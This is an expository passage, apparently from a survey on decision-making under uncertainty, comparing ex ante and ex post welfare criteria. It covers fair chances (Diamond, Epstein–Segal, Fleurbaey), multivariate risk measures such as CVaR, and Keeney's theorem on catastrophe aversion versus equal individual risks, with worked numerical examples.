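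Edi Karni and Zvi Safra attributed the concern for fairness to individuals. In their model, as Mongin and Pivato describe it, each person has a personal preference and a moral preference that favours randomising, and gives some weight to each. This could explain why even A might want a fair procedure, but it doesn't reconcile that wish with the independence axiom. Anyone who is indifferent between two options but strictly prefers a coin toss between them violates the axiom, whether that person is a planner or one of the parties.

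### Epstein and Segal's quadratic rule

Epstein and Segal accept Diamond's judgement and change the theorem to fit it. They keep the Pareto principle and expected utility for individuals but replace society's independence axiom with two others.

- **Mixture symmetry:** if society is indifferent between $p$ and $q$, it is also indifferent between a lottery that gives $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and $q$ otherwise, and one with those two probabilities swapped. In Diamond's case, a two-thirds chance for A is as good as a two-thirds chance for B.
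- **Randomisation preference:** if society is indifferent between $p$ and $q$, but one person prefers $p$ and another prefers $q$, then society strictly prefers an even chance of each to either one for certain.

Together with continuity, these conditions hold exactly when society ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities $u_i$:

$$W(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}u_iu_j+\sum_i b_iu_i$$

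The function must increase with each person's expected utility. It must also favour compromise, meaning that if two different lists of expected utilities score the same, their average scores higher.

For two people, a simple example is $W=u_1+u_2+u_1u_2$. Giving the good to A produces expected utilities of 1 and 0, so $W=1$. A fair coin gives each person 0.5, so $W=0.5+0.5+0.25=1.25$. A coin weighted 75% to 25% in favor of either person gives $W=1.1875$. The fair coin scores highest because the product $u_1u_2$ is largest when the chances are equal.

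The quadratic form comes from mixture symmetry. For any quadratic $W$ and any two lists of expected utilities $u$ and $v$,

$$W(\alpha u+(1-\alpha)v)-W((1-\alpha)u+\alpha v)=(2\alpha-1)\,[W(u)-W(v)]$$

If $u$ and $v$ score the same, the right-hand side is zero, so swapping the probabilities makes no difference.

Epstein and Segal argue, plausibly, that if two groups' claims balance, preferring to give one group the larger chance would be a bias. But they reject a similar axiom for three equally good options, under which the planner would be indifferent to swapping the chances of two while the third keeps its own. Letting the third option be the same as the second shows that this axiom would make randomising worthless. The appeal to symmetry therefore has limits, and a designer who finds it unconvincing needn't use a quadratic. Epstein and Segal say that any function of expected utilities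 that strictly favours compromise can express a concern for fair chances. Adding the square roots of the expected utilities, for example, gives 1 for the outright gift and about 1.41 for the toss.

The simple function above fails when losses are large. In the first section's example, the dangerous policy gave the agent an expected outcome of 10 and the neighbour −10, so $W=10-10-100=-100$. Raising the agent's outcome to 11 lowers $W$ to −109 even though nobody is worse off. The function increases with both utilities only when both are above −1.

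Epstein and Segal's own example, for two people with positive utilities, is the quadratic rule $\lambda(u_1^2+u_2^2)+2u_1u_2$, where $0\le\lambda<1$. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, its ranking approaches that of the ordinary sum. At $\lambda=0$, the rule gives the same ranking as the Nash product, so the choice of zero utility matters here too. Mongin and Pivato add that if utilities derived from gambles don't measure welfare, this is as much a problem for the quadratic rule as for Harsanyi's sum.

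Because the rule depends only on expected utilities, it gives the same 1.25 to a compromise that leaves both people with 0.5 for certain. Fleurbaey objects that the compromise should rank higher because both people end up equally well off. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011) illustrate this criticism with a similar example in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*.

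### Tossing the coin again

Suppose the planner tosses the coin and A wins. Handing over the good now scores 1, while another toss scores 1.25. A planner who ignores earlier tosses will toss again after every win, so nobody will ever get the good. An agent that chooses its actions at random could face the same problem at every step.

Epstein and Segal answer that B's earlier chance still counts. The planner should judge each remaining option as part of the whole lottery, including the branch that didn't happen. B would have received the good on tails, which had a probability of one half. If A receives it on heads, each has an overall chance of 50% and $W=1.25$. If the planner tosses again on heads, A's overall chance falls to 25%, B's rises to 75% and $W$ falls to 1.1875, so the planner keeps to the first result.

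The same calculation gives an updated welfare function for use after heads. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, it is

$$W^*=3u_1+2u_2+u_1u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the expected utilities of A and B from that point on. Giving the good to A scores 3 and tossing again scores 2.75. The function gives B less weight because B has already had a chance that A did not share.

Past chances can affect later decisions about other goods as well. In another of Epstein and Segal's examples, a planner has one indivisible unit of health and two units of money to divide between two people. Health adds 10 to either person's utility, one unit of money adds 2 and two units add 3. The planner maximises the product of their expected utilities, and the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Suppose person 1 wins the health. A planner who forgets about the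 toss will then give both units of money to person 2, because 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. A planner who takes the toss into account uses the updated function $u_1u_2+12u_1+2u_2$, which gives 172 for the original plan and 156 for the change, and so still shares the money equally.

This avoids the endless tossing, but only if the planner keeps a record of chances that people had but lost. Two planners facing the same people, goods and probabilities may have to act differently because of what could have happened earlier but didn't. Epstein and Segal welcome this as respect for the process. It also conflicts with consequentialism, which they define, following the economist Peter Hammond, as the view that forgone alternatives have no effect on the present choice.

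Epstein and Segal's answer also helps against another of Harsanyi's arguments from 1975. He argued that even if lotteries do make a choice fairer, there is no need for official ones, because a "great biological lottery" already decides who is born with which talents. If there were a need, governments might have reason to reshuffle people's genes at random. Epstein and Segal reply that, seen from before birth, everyone has already had a chance at the best genes, so a reshuffle would be like a second toss and would make things worse. As Sen had pointed out, the simple sum is the same with or without the reshuffle.

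They make the same point with organ transplants. If transplants were free and safe, the state could force a randomly selected healthy person to swap organs with a sick one. One person would be healthy and one sick either way, so the sum gives no reason to object. A planner who counts past chances can refuse because chance has already determined who is sick.

The difficulty is deciding when to start counting people's chances. In an example from Epstein and Segal, two people differ only in eye colour and one of them must go to war. If counting starts before birth and the rule has always been to draft whoever has green eyes, the chance assignment of eye colour has already served as a lottery. If counting starts now, the planner should toss a coin. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that their model leaves the starting time and the initial weights undecided. This is a serious gap, because a planner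 could defend discrimination on almost any inborn trait by saying that everyone once had a fair chance of being born without it.

### Individuals who value chances differently

Epstein and Segal gave up the independence axiom for society but kept it for individuals. Doing the reverse can also favour the coin toss. If each of two people values the good at 1 and a half chance of it at 0.6, the values add up to 1.2 for the toss and 1 for giving the good to one of them outright. A planner who maximises this sum prefers the toss even if she doesn't care about fairness.

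Ordinary risk aversion, however, favors the outright gift over the toss. Rank-dependent utility theory, a leading alternative to expected utility, can represent caution by shrinking the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. If people square that probability, a half chance is worth only 0.25 to each of them. The toss then scores 0.5, while the outright gift still scores 1.

CVaR has a stronger effect. A half chance of the good is worth 0 over the worst 5% of cases, so the two parties' CVaRs add up to 0 for the coin toss and 1 for giving the good to one party outright. If the planner must assign a loss of 1,000 instead, the totals are −2,000 for the toss and −1,000 for picking a victim. An agent that applies CVaR to each party's row and adds the results will avoid the fair coin, which is the opposite of what Diamond wanted.

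Aversion to unequal prospects can reverse this, but only if it is stronger than the individuals' aversion to risk. In the quadratic example, it is too weak when probabilities are squared, because the value of the toss is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.5625, still well below 1.

One could also treat a chance as a good in its own right, with diminishing value, so that going from no chance to a half chance is worth more than going from a half chance to certainty. If A and B value chances in the same way, a fair coin gives the highest total value. If they don't, a biased coin can give a higher total. Suppose a chance $p$ is worth $\sqrt{p}$ to A and $p$ to B. A fair coin gives a total of about 1.21, but giving A a 25% chance and B a 75% chance gives 1.25. B then gets three times A's chance, even though both would benefit equally from the good.

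### Experiments on fair chances

Experiments can test whether people act as if fair chances matter, though not whether fair chances ought to matter. In *Dictating the Risk*, Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012) used versions of the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to pass on to a recipient, who has no say. Their instructions describe several independent rounds with payment in cash. In the standard task, the recipient got the money the dictator passed on. In others, giving more raised the recipient's chance of winning a prize, or made the dictator's own payoff risky.

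Dictators gave an average of 21% of their money in the standard task and 15% when the gift bought the recipient a chance of a prize. Those who gave more in the standard task were also more likely to equalise the two people's chances when payoffs were risky. Brock and colleagues conclude that neither a purely ex ante nor a purely ex post concern for fairness can explain this pattern. Someone who compares only expected payoffs (ex ante) has no reason to give less when the gift is a chance worth the same amount on average, and someone who compares only final payoffs (ex post) has no reason to equalise the chances when only one person can win.

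Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment with the same main title, *Dictating the Risk*, argue that the case against a purely ex ante explanation is weak because the most relevant tasks did not produce significantly different results and the tasks differed in what they disclosed. They also object to the assumption that participants are risk-neutral. A 10% chance of $100 is worth less than $10 to a cautious person, so a dictator who compares the value of people's prospects might well give a different amount. Beaud, Lefebvre and Rosaz (2023), in *Other-Regarding Preferences and Giving Decision in a Risky Environment*, also rely on risk neutrality to derive the prediction that risk to the recipient should generally change how much people with a purely ex post view give.

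Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2016) replied to the comment in *Dictating the Risk*. They had originally concluded that a mixture of both concerns may describe behaviour best. Freundt and Lange (2017) list four experiments that also suggest both matter, including an earlier one by Krawczyk and Le Lec themselves. Still, a dictator pays for fairness with their own money, while Diamond's planner gives up nothing by tossing the coin. The size of the gifts is therefore weak evidence of how much weight a planner should put on equal chances.

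## Taking risk first or welfare first: the formulas compared

People may care about both chances and results, but an agent needs a formula that turns the whole outcome table into one score. Let $X_i$ be party $i$'s row of the table, $\rho$ a risk measure and $W$ a welfare function. There are two ways to combine them:

$$\text{Risk first: } W\big(\rho(X_1),\dots,\rho(X_n)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{Welfare first: } \rho\big(W(X_1,\dots,X_n)\big)$$

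Taking risk first gives an ex ante criterion, and taking welfare first gives an ex post one. Economists mostly use the average for $\rho$, but a risk-averse agent needs something like CVaR. Engineers face the same choice when they optimise several objectives under uncertainty. In *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024) call taking risk first "robustify then scalarise" and taking welfare first "scalarise then robustify".

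### What the designer has to know

Taking risk first requires only the distribution of each party's own outcomes. If each of ten parties either has an accident or doesn't, ten probabilities are enough. Taking welfare first usually requires the probability of every combination of outcomes, and in this example there are 1,024 combinations. Accident statistics may supply the ten individual probabilities but rarely the probabilities of the combinations.

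Taking risk first also lets each party have a different risk measure. In *Robust decisions for heterogeneous agents via certainty equivalents* (2024), a planner makes investment decisions for people who differ in how much they dislike risk. The planner finds each person's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they consider as good as the gamble, and then applies a second utility function to those amounts. A designer who takes welfare first can't give each party a different risk measure, because that method combines everyone's outcomes into one number per state before applying the risk measure.

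### Four policies and six scores

Suppose a fair coin decides between two states, and the agent can choose among four policies for Ann and Bob.

| Policy | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| R | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| S | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The next table scores them in six ways. The equally distributed equivalent is the outcome that would be as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. With square roots, the designer averages the square roots of people's outcomes and squares the result, so 4 and 0 are as good as 1 each. With two equally likely states, CVaR over the worst half is the outcome in the worse state.

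| Score | Order | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expectation | Risk first | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Expected minimum | Welfare first | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Expected sum of square roots | Welfare first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.76 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent (square root) | Welfare first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| CVaR (worst half) of the total | Welfare first | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Sum of the parties' CVaRs (worst half) | Risk first | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

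P and Q tie in all four welfare-first rows because one person has 4 and the other has 0 however the coin lands. Diamond objected to this indifference to fair chances. The risk-first rows rank P and Q in opposite orders. From P to Q, the lowest expectation rises from 0 to 2 because the toss gives Bob a chance of getting 4, while the sum of CVaRs falls from 4 to 0 because the toss could also leave Ann with 0.

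Q and R tie in both risk-first rows because each person has an even chance of 4 or 0 under either policy. Taking welfare first can favour either policy, depending on the formula. The expected minimum favours R, since under R everyone always gets the same amount. The CVaR of the total favours Q, because one person's gain always offsets the other's loss. Which formula is right depends on whether it is worse for people to lose together, which the next section discusses.

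The sum of square roots takes welfare first but still gives Q and R the same score. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the designer would get the same result by averaging the square roots along each row and then adding the averages. A score of this kind can be calculated without the probabilities of combinations of outcomes.

Multiplying outcomes shows how much their combinations can matter. The product of Ann's and Bob's expected outcomes is 4 for both Q and R, but the expected product of their outcomes is 0 for Q and 8 for R. If Ann and Bob each tossed their own coin, the expected product would also be 4, because the expected product of independent quantities equals the product of their expected values.

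All-or-nothing standards of fairness can make the gap extreme. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have somebody else's share. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) describes an allocation of uncertain goods that is envy-free by expected values but has a less than 1% chance of being envy-free once people learn the actual values. Another allocation is not envy-free by expected values but has a 99% chance of being envy-free afterwards.

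The same choice comes up in deciding where to put a public facility. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) compares minimising the highest expected cost with minimising the expected highest cost. Suppose two people live at opposite ends of a street one kilometre long, and a coin toss decides which end gets a clinic. Each person's expected walk is half a kilometre, the same as if the clinic were in the middle, so both plans have the same highest expected cost. But after the toss one of them has to walk the full kilometre, so the expected highest cost is twice that of putting the clinic in the middle.

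### Losses that cannot happen together

The parties' CVaRs under Q add up to 0 because the sum combines Ann's loss on tails with Bob's loss on heads, and these losses never happen together. In general, the CVaR of a total is at least as high as the sum of the separate CVaRs. *Robust Multicriteria Risk-Averse Stochastic Programming Models* (Liu, Küçükyavuz and Noyan, 2015) includes this property, called superadditivity, in its definition of a coherent risk measure.

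With many parties, the difference can be very large. Suppose 1,000 neighbours each face an independent 1% chance of losing 100. Each neighbour's CVaR over the worst 5% is −20, so the CVaRs add up to −20,000. But in the worst 5% of cases overall, an average of only about 17 neighbours lose 100, so the CVaR of the total is about −1,700. An agent that adds up CVaRs would therefore weigh the risk at twenty times the expected loss of 1,000.

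Mastrogiacomo, Rocca and Tarsia, in *Multi-objective optimization and its connection to multivariate risk measures*, study a method with the same feature. They judge each objective by its own worst-case probability distribution, which they show is equivalent to minimising certain risk measures that return a list of numbers. They then look for decisions where improving any one objective would make another worse, which postpones the choice of a welfare function.

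Taking risk first does have an advantage in the earlier case where somebody across the street gains the 1,000 that the neighbour loses. The gain and loss cancel in the total, so no risk measure applied to the total reflects the danger. When each person's CVaR over the worst 5% is calculated separately, the neighbour still contributes −200 and the person across the street contributes 0. The dangerous policy then totals −190 and ranks below the safe one, even though the welfare function is still a plain sum.

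Whether such cancelling is acceptable depends on whether the winner can compensate the loser. *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets* (2015) shows this for banks and other financial institutions. If money can move between them without limit once the outcome is known, the risk of the whole system depends only on the sum of their positions. Likewise, if Ann and Bob could share their winnings under Q, each would have 2 for certain, but an injury is harder to share than money.

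### Fleurbaey's objections

Fleurbaey argues that ex ante equality is irrational. His example is a climate change that will help some latitudes and hurt others, but nobody knows which. Suppose two regions have 3 each, and the change will leave them with either 5.2 and 1 or 1 and 5.2, with equal probability. Each region's expected outcome rises to 3.1, so a planner who maximises the lowest expectation approves. But this planner considers 5.2 and 1 worse than 3 and 3, and so would reject the change after learning which region would gain, whichever it was.

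Fleurbaey imagines an omniscient being who shares the planner's views about final outcomes and knows which state is true. The planner can work out that this being would advise against the change, so going ahead makes little sense. A planner who adds up outcomes also approves the change, but does so consistently, because it raises the total from 6 to 6.2 in both states.

Fleurbaey assumes, as Broome proposed, that the numbers already include the value of the chance the losing region had, so pointing to that chance doesn't answer his objection. Because the objection relies on this assumption, it won't persuade someone who thinks that chances matter but doesn't want to include their value in the outcomes.

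Fleurbaey objects to how ex post sums of concave utilities, such as the sum of square roots, rank R and S. He assumes that expected outcomes correctly measure each person's interests beforehand. By that standard, Ann and Bob are both better off with R, which gives each of them an average of 2. They are also equally well off in every state, so inequality can't be a reason to overrule them. Yet the sum of square roots favours S, and would still do so if S gave them only 1.01 each. The square root is meant to express a dislike of inequality, but it also makes the planner more averse to risk than Ann or Bob.

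### The expected equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey looks for a criterion that avoids both faults and still allows inequality aversion. He imposes three conditions:

- Dominance: the statewise dominance described earlier, or a strict version in which a policy that is better in every state is better overall.
- Weak Pareto for equal risk: if two policies both keep everyone equal in every state, and everyone's expected outcome is higher under one of them, that policy is better.
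- Weak Pareto for no risk: between two policies without risk, one that makes everyone better off is better.

Let $\pi_s$ be the probability of state $s$, $U^s$ the list of everyone's outcomes in that state, and $e(U^s)$ its equally distributed equivalent. The theorem states that the planner must prefer whichever policy has the higher value of

$$\sum_s \pi_s\,e(U^s)$$

The proof replaces unequal outcomes with equal ones:

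1. In each state, find the equal outcome that the planner considers as good as the actual distribution. With square roots, this is 1 each for both states of Q.
2. Give everyone that outcome instead. By dominance, the new policy is as good as the old one.
3. Everyone now faces the same risk, so Pareto for equal risk ranks the new policies by their expected outcomes.

The theorem leaves ties open unless the planner's ranking is also continuous. It doesn't say how much to dislike inequality either. The average of everyone's outcomes satisfies all the conditions, and so does the minimum. For a concave function $\varphi$, such as the square root, Fleurbaey's standard example is

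$$e(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\varphi^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\varphi(u_i)\right)$$

Within a single state, this formula ranks distributions exactly as the sum of the $\varphi(u_i)$ does. But it also applies the inverse function $\varphi^{-1}$, which undoes the curvature when everyone has the same $u_i$. If Ann and Bob both have 4, the result is 4, so R scores 2 and beats S.

The criterion can still reject a policy that everyone prefers if that policy creates inequality. Q gives Ann and Bob an expected outcome of 2 each, but it scores 1, below S's 1.9. Fleurbaey defends this ranking on the grounds that the planner knows one of them will end up with 0 under Q, and that this person would have chosen S if fully informed. Ann and Bob both accept the gamble only because they don't know which of them it will be. Under R, the planner knows no more than they do. Fleurbaey concedes that this argument is weaker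 if the world is truly indeterministic, but he thinks most practical risk is ignorance of facts that already exist.

The proof does not depend on using the average, so a designer can adapt the criterion for a cautious agent. If all parties value their own prospects with the same translation-invariant risk measure $\rho$, the same steps yield a criterion that applies $\rho$ to the equally distributed equivalent. With CVaR over the worst half, P, Q, R and S score 1, 1, 0 and 1.9. S now beats R, but this time the parties agree, because each prefers a sure 1.9 to a worst case of 0.

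Fleurbaey also considers unequal people whose ranking never changes. Suppose Bob has 1 whatever happens, and Ann can take either 9.9 for certain or an even chance of 16 or 4. The gamble gives Ann a higher expected outcome, 10, and she stays ahead of Bob either way. But the square-root version scores the gamble at 4.25 and the sure 9.9 at 4.30. If the planner must respect expected outcomes whenever nobody changes rank, treat people alike and have a continuous ranking, it must use a sorted rule with fixed weights. With the earlier weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the gamble scores 3.70 and the sure 9.9 scores 3.67. This makes the sorted rule attractive for a designer who wants to limit how often the agent overrules people.

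### People who are not affected

The criterion's main drawback is that nobody can assess one group's risks without knowing how well off everyone else is. Suppose Bob has 2 for certain and Ann chooses between a sure 2 and an even chance of 4 or 0. The gamble leaves her expected outcome the same and doesn't affect Bob, but with square roots it lowers the score from 2 to 1.71, because Ann and Bob end up unequal whether she wins or loses.

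Bob's level also matters if the planner uses the expected minimum. When Bob has 2, the gamble lowers the score from 2 to 1, but when he has 5, both of Ann's options score 2. The plain sum, the sum of square roots and the sum of square roots of expected outcomes avoid this problem because Bob contributes a separate term that is the same for both of Ann's options.

Fleurbaey points out that in real life the only people who face no risk are the dead. If the planner counts them, a decision about future risks depends on how well off past generations were. If the planner doesn't, the ranking of the options can change as people die, even though nothing else about the options has changed.

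One might try to fix this with another condition. If only some people face a risk, and they all face the same one, the planner should follow their expected outcomes. Fleurbaey shows that this rules out inequality aversion altogether. Compare three policies:

| Policy | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann gambles | 4.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
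| Both gamble | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

By the new condition, Ann's gamble is better than the safe policy, because only she faces the risk and her expected outcome is 2.1. The safe policy is better than the joint gamble, where each person expects only 1.9, so Ann's gamble should also be better than the joint gamble. But a planner who looks at the minimum prefers the joint gamble on heads, by 2.9 to 2, and on tails, by 0.9 to 0.1, so dominance requires the opposite ranking. A planner with milder inequality aversion faces the same contradiction if the gambles' expected outcomes are close enough to the safe policy's. Only a weighted sum of expected outcomes satisfies both the new condition and dominance.

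Fleurbaey calls this a serious challenge and offers partial answers. Under the sorted rule, future generations need to be careful about risk only if bad luck could leave them worse off than their ancestors. He compares this to familiar principles of sustainability. He also expects few inconsistencies in practice, because most decisions about the future also affect people alive now.

These answers help less with an agent that serves a particular list of parties. Adding a bystander whom the agent can't affect may change which risks the agent takes for everyone else, and the designer needs to know how well off that bystander is.

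### Mixing the two orders

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, argue for considering inequality and uncertainty together. They discuss three policies with the same structure as R, Q and P. It seems reasonable to rank them in that order, because R avoids unequal results and Q at least gives both people a chance. The lowest expectation ties R with Q, and the expected minimum ties Q with P. Averaging the two scores produces the full ranking, with P at 0, Q at 1 and R at 2, while S gets 1.9. Their family of criteria includes a similar average that uses the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.

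Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, argue that some such compromise is unavoidable. In their example, a country with two economic sectors must decide whether to open to trade. Without trade, workers in both sectors earn $1,000 a month. With trade, one sector's wages become either $1,500 or $600. If these are equally likely, nobody's expected wage falls and one sector's rises to $1,050, but the expected lowest wage drops from $1,000 to $800.

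Their theorem shows that, under five conditions, the overall score lies strictly between the risk-first and welfare-first scores whenever these differ. The most important condition here is a version of dominance. A policy that is at least as good as another in every state and for every person is at least as good overall, and it is strictly better overall if it is also better in some state or for some person.

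Two comparisons show why this rules out both pure orders. With square roots, the planner considers Q as good in each state as giving both people 1, so a pure welfare-first score ranks the two policies equally. But Q gives each person a higher expected outcome, which Gajdos and Maurin's condition requires the planner to count. Giving both people 2 for certain gives each person the same expected outcome as Q, so a pure risk-first score based on averages ranks those two policies equally, even though the certain one is better in both states.

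A planner who uses a mixture can still choose what Fleurbaey considers irrational. If the change in his climate example instead gave one region 9.2 and left the other with 1, the lowest expectation would be 5.1 and the expected minimum would be 1. Their average of 3.05 is higher than the original 3, so the planner would approve the change even though its result would be worse by the planner's own standard in either state. The planner may also overrule people, since a mixture ranks Q, at 1, below S, at 1.9, even though both people have a higher expected outcome under Q.

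Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, make both complaints about mixtures, including the mixture Gajdos had helped to develop with Maurin. The charge of overruling people is somewhat weaker against Gajdos and Maurin, because they were ranking distributions of income and made no assumptions about what individuals prefer.

The 2015 paper tries to include fair chances within each person's outcome. In its main example, person $i$'s situation in state $s$ is a blend of the actual outcome and the expected one:

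$$y_{is}=\lambda u_{is}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[u_i]$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, losing a fair toss under Q leaves Bob at 1, because his expected outcome was 2, whereas having no chance under P leaves him at 0. One criterion that fits the paper's framework then takes the expected geometric mean of these blends, after adding a constant $\gamma$ to each:

$$\sum_s\pi_s\left(\prod_i(y_{is}+\gamma)\right)^{1/n}$$

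With $\gamma=1$, and subtracting 1 at the end, the scores are 1.24 for P, 1.83 for Q, 2 for R and 1.9 for S. This ranks R above Q and Q above P, as desired. The formula also follows people's expected outcomes when people are always equally well off. An unaffected person's level of welfare no longer matters, but their presence still makes the planner more cautious about other people's risks.

The formula breaks down if a blended outcome falls to $-\gamma$ or below. To cover the neighbour's loss of 1,000, the designer would need a large $\gamma$, which brings the result close to an ordinary average and removes most of the inequality aversion. If a planner also wants an unaffected person's presence to make no difference, and respects people's own valuations when everyone is equal, the criterion can't respond to unequal results at all. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe the choice as one among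 three evils: irrationality, paternalism and non-separability (being unable to judge one group's risks separately).

### Risk measures for several parties at once

Another approach is to score the whole table with a single multivariate risk measure. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, looks for scores with three properties. They depend only on the joint distribution of outcomes, they never fall when outcomes improve, and adding the same independent risk to two options never changes their ranking. Every such score has the form

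$$\Phi(X)=\int K_a(q\cdot X)\,dm(a,q),\qquad K_a(Z)=\frac{1}{a}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{aZ}\big]$$

Here $q$ lists the weights on the parties, and $q\cdot X$ is the weighted total. $K_a$ is a certainty equivalent that is risk-averse when $a$ is negative and equals the average when $a=0$. The measure $m$ averages over choices of $q$ and $a$.

Different choices of $m$ give both orders as special cases. With $a=-1$ throughout, if $m$ puts everything on equal weights, the designer averages Ann's and Bob's outcomes before considering risk, and P, Q, R and S score 2, 2, 0.67 and 1.9. If $m$ divides its weight between "Ann only" and "Bob only", the designer evaluates each person's risk before averaging, and Q drops to 0.67. An equal mix of these two choices of $m$ puts Q at 1.34, between P and R.

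P scores 2 in every case, the same as giving both people 2 for certain. When nothing is uncertain, the condition about independent risks makes the score linear, so with equal weights only the total counts. Whitmeyer motivates the framework partly by noting that a planner may care if one group receives everything. His scores can penalise the risk of such a result, but not the result itself when it is certain. A designer who wants to avoid P because Bob gets nothing has to drop one of the three properties. CVaR is also outside this family, because the CVaR of a sum of independent risks doesn't generally equal the sum of their CVaRs.

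Liu, Küçükyavuz and Noyan's method deals with disagreement about the weights. They take the lowest CVaR over a set $C$ of acceptable weights:

$$\min_{c\in C}\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(\sum_i c_iX_i\Big)$$

Suppose the weights add up to 1 and each can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. At $\alpha=1$, where CVaR is the average, P, Q, R and S score 1.2, 2, 2 and 1.9. Applying the sorted rule to expected outcomes, a risk-first method, gives the same scores. When CVaR averages only the worst half of outcomes, the scores become 1.2, 1.2, 0 and 1.9. These match a welfare-first method, which applies the sorted rule in each state and takes the lower score. Making the formula more cautious therefore also changes how it treats fair chances, which a designer could easily overlook.

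### When the order makes no difference

Tu and colleagues list some combinations for which both orders lead to the same choice, including the average with a weighted sum and the worst case with a minimum. The order doesn't matter in the second combination because the lowest cell in the table is the same whether one searches by row or by column. That combination gives P, Q and R a score of 0, regardless of anything else about them.

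Hayashi and Lombardi (2018), in *Fair social decision under uncertainty and belief disagreements*, cite results showing that if the two orders must always agree, only the utilitarian sum remains. (Combining the worst case with a minimum presumably doesn't qualify because it ignores most improvements.) They conclude that a planner has to choose an order, and find the ex ante approach more flexible for anyone who wants to respect people's own expected utilities. Under that approach, such a planner can still give more weight to people who are worse off, while the ex post approach allows only a sum, with no aversion to inequality or uncertainty.

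Tu and colleagues suggest taking risk first if the agent will use the same decision many times and only the combined result matters, and welfare first if each use should go well. They note that researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning give similar advice about whether to maximise the welfare of expected returns or the expected welfare.

As the table shows, Q's expected minimum is 0 when it is played once. If Ann and Bob play it 400 times with a fresh toss each time, and the planner averages each person's outcomes over all the rounds, the expected minimum rises to about 1.92, which is close to the risk-first score of 2 and slightly better than S. Repetition helps only if the same two people play every round and good rounds make up for bad ones. If a bad toss can kill somebody, later rounds can't compensate, so the designer has reason to treat each use of the policy as a single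 case even if the agent follows it every day.

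## Avoiding mass disasters against sharing risk equally

If one bad toss can kill people, the number who die together may also matter. Suppose an agent's policy exposes each of a hundred neighbours to a 1% risk of death. One person dies on average, but the deaths can be distributed in different ways. The policy might always kill exactly one neighbour, drawn at random. The neighbours might face separate accidents, which usually kill nobody, one person or two. Or there might be a 1% chance of a single accident that kills all hundred.

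Catastrophe aversion means preferring, at equal expected losses, that losses not fall on many parties at once. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define it by the spread of the total. Let $d$ and $d'$ be the numbers of deaths under two policies with the same average. The first policy is more catastrophic if

$$\mathbb{E}[f(d)]\le\mathbb{E}[f(d')]\quad\text{for every concave } f$$

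Concave functions penalise spread, so everyone who dislikes spread, however slightly, must agree on the ranking. Someone who prefers the more catastrophic policy is catastrophe-accepting, and someone who has no preference is catastrophe-neutral.

Neither attitude is obviously right. The U.S. President and Vice President travel separately so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four should fly together if they must choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, and nobody knows which. Each person has a 75% chance of surviving either way. If they fly separately, one will certainly die and leave three people grieving. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die but almost no chance of bereavement.

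### Keeney's theorem

Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference for equal individual risks. The smallest case has two people whose risks are independent. The table shows three ways to divide 0.2 expected deaths between them.

| Individual risks | Neither dies | One dies | Both die | Average deaths in worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
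| 20% and 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1 |
| 15% and 5% | 80.75% | 18.5% | 0.75% | 1.15 |
| 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 1.2 |

Moving from 15% and 5% to 10% each raises the chance that both die, and also the chance that neither does. This happens with any starting risks $p_1>p_2$. If the planner moves an amount $\delta$ of risk from the first person to the second, the chance that both die becomes

$$(p_1-\delta)(p_2+\delta)=p_1p_2+\delta(p_1-p_2-\delta)$$

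The last term is positive as long as $\delta$ is smaller than the original gap. Expected deaths stay the same, so the chance of no deaths must rise by the same amount, and the chance of exactly one must fall by twice as much.

Suppose the planner judges policies only by the number of deaths, and counts two deaths as $c$ times as bad as one. The expected harm is $0.185+0.0075c$ with unequal risks and $0.18+0.01c$ with equal ones. Equal risks are better only if $c$ is below 2, so that the second death adds less harm than the first. Catastrophe aversion requires $c$ to be above 2, so the planner can't both be averse to catastrophes and prefer equal risks.

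The last column of the table should worry a designer. An agent that applies CVaR to total deaths prefers risks of 15% and 5% to an equal split, and most prefers to put the whole risk on one person. With a hundred people and ten expected deaths, it would rather kill ten chosen people for certain, which gives a CVaR of 10, than expose everyone to an independent 10% risk, which gives a CVaR of about 17. A rule that equalises individual risks leads to the opposite choices and accepts a wider spread of total losses.

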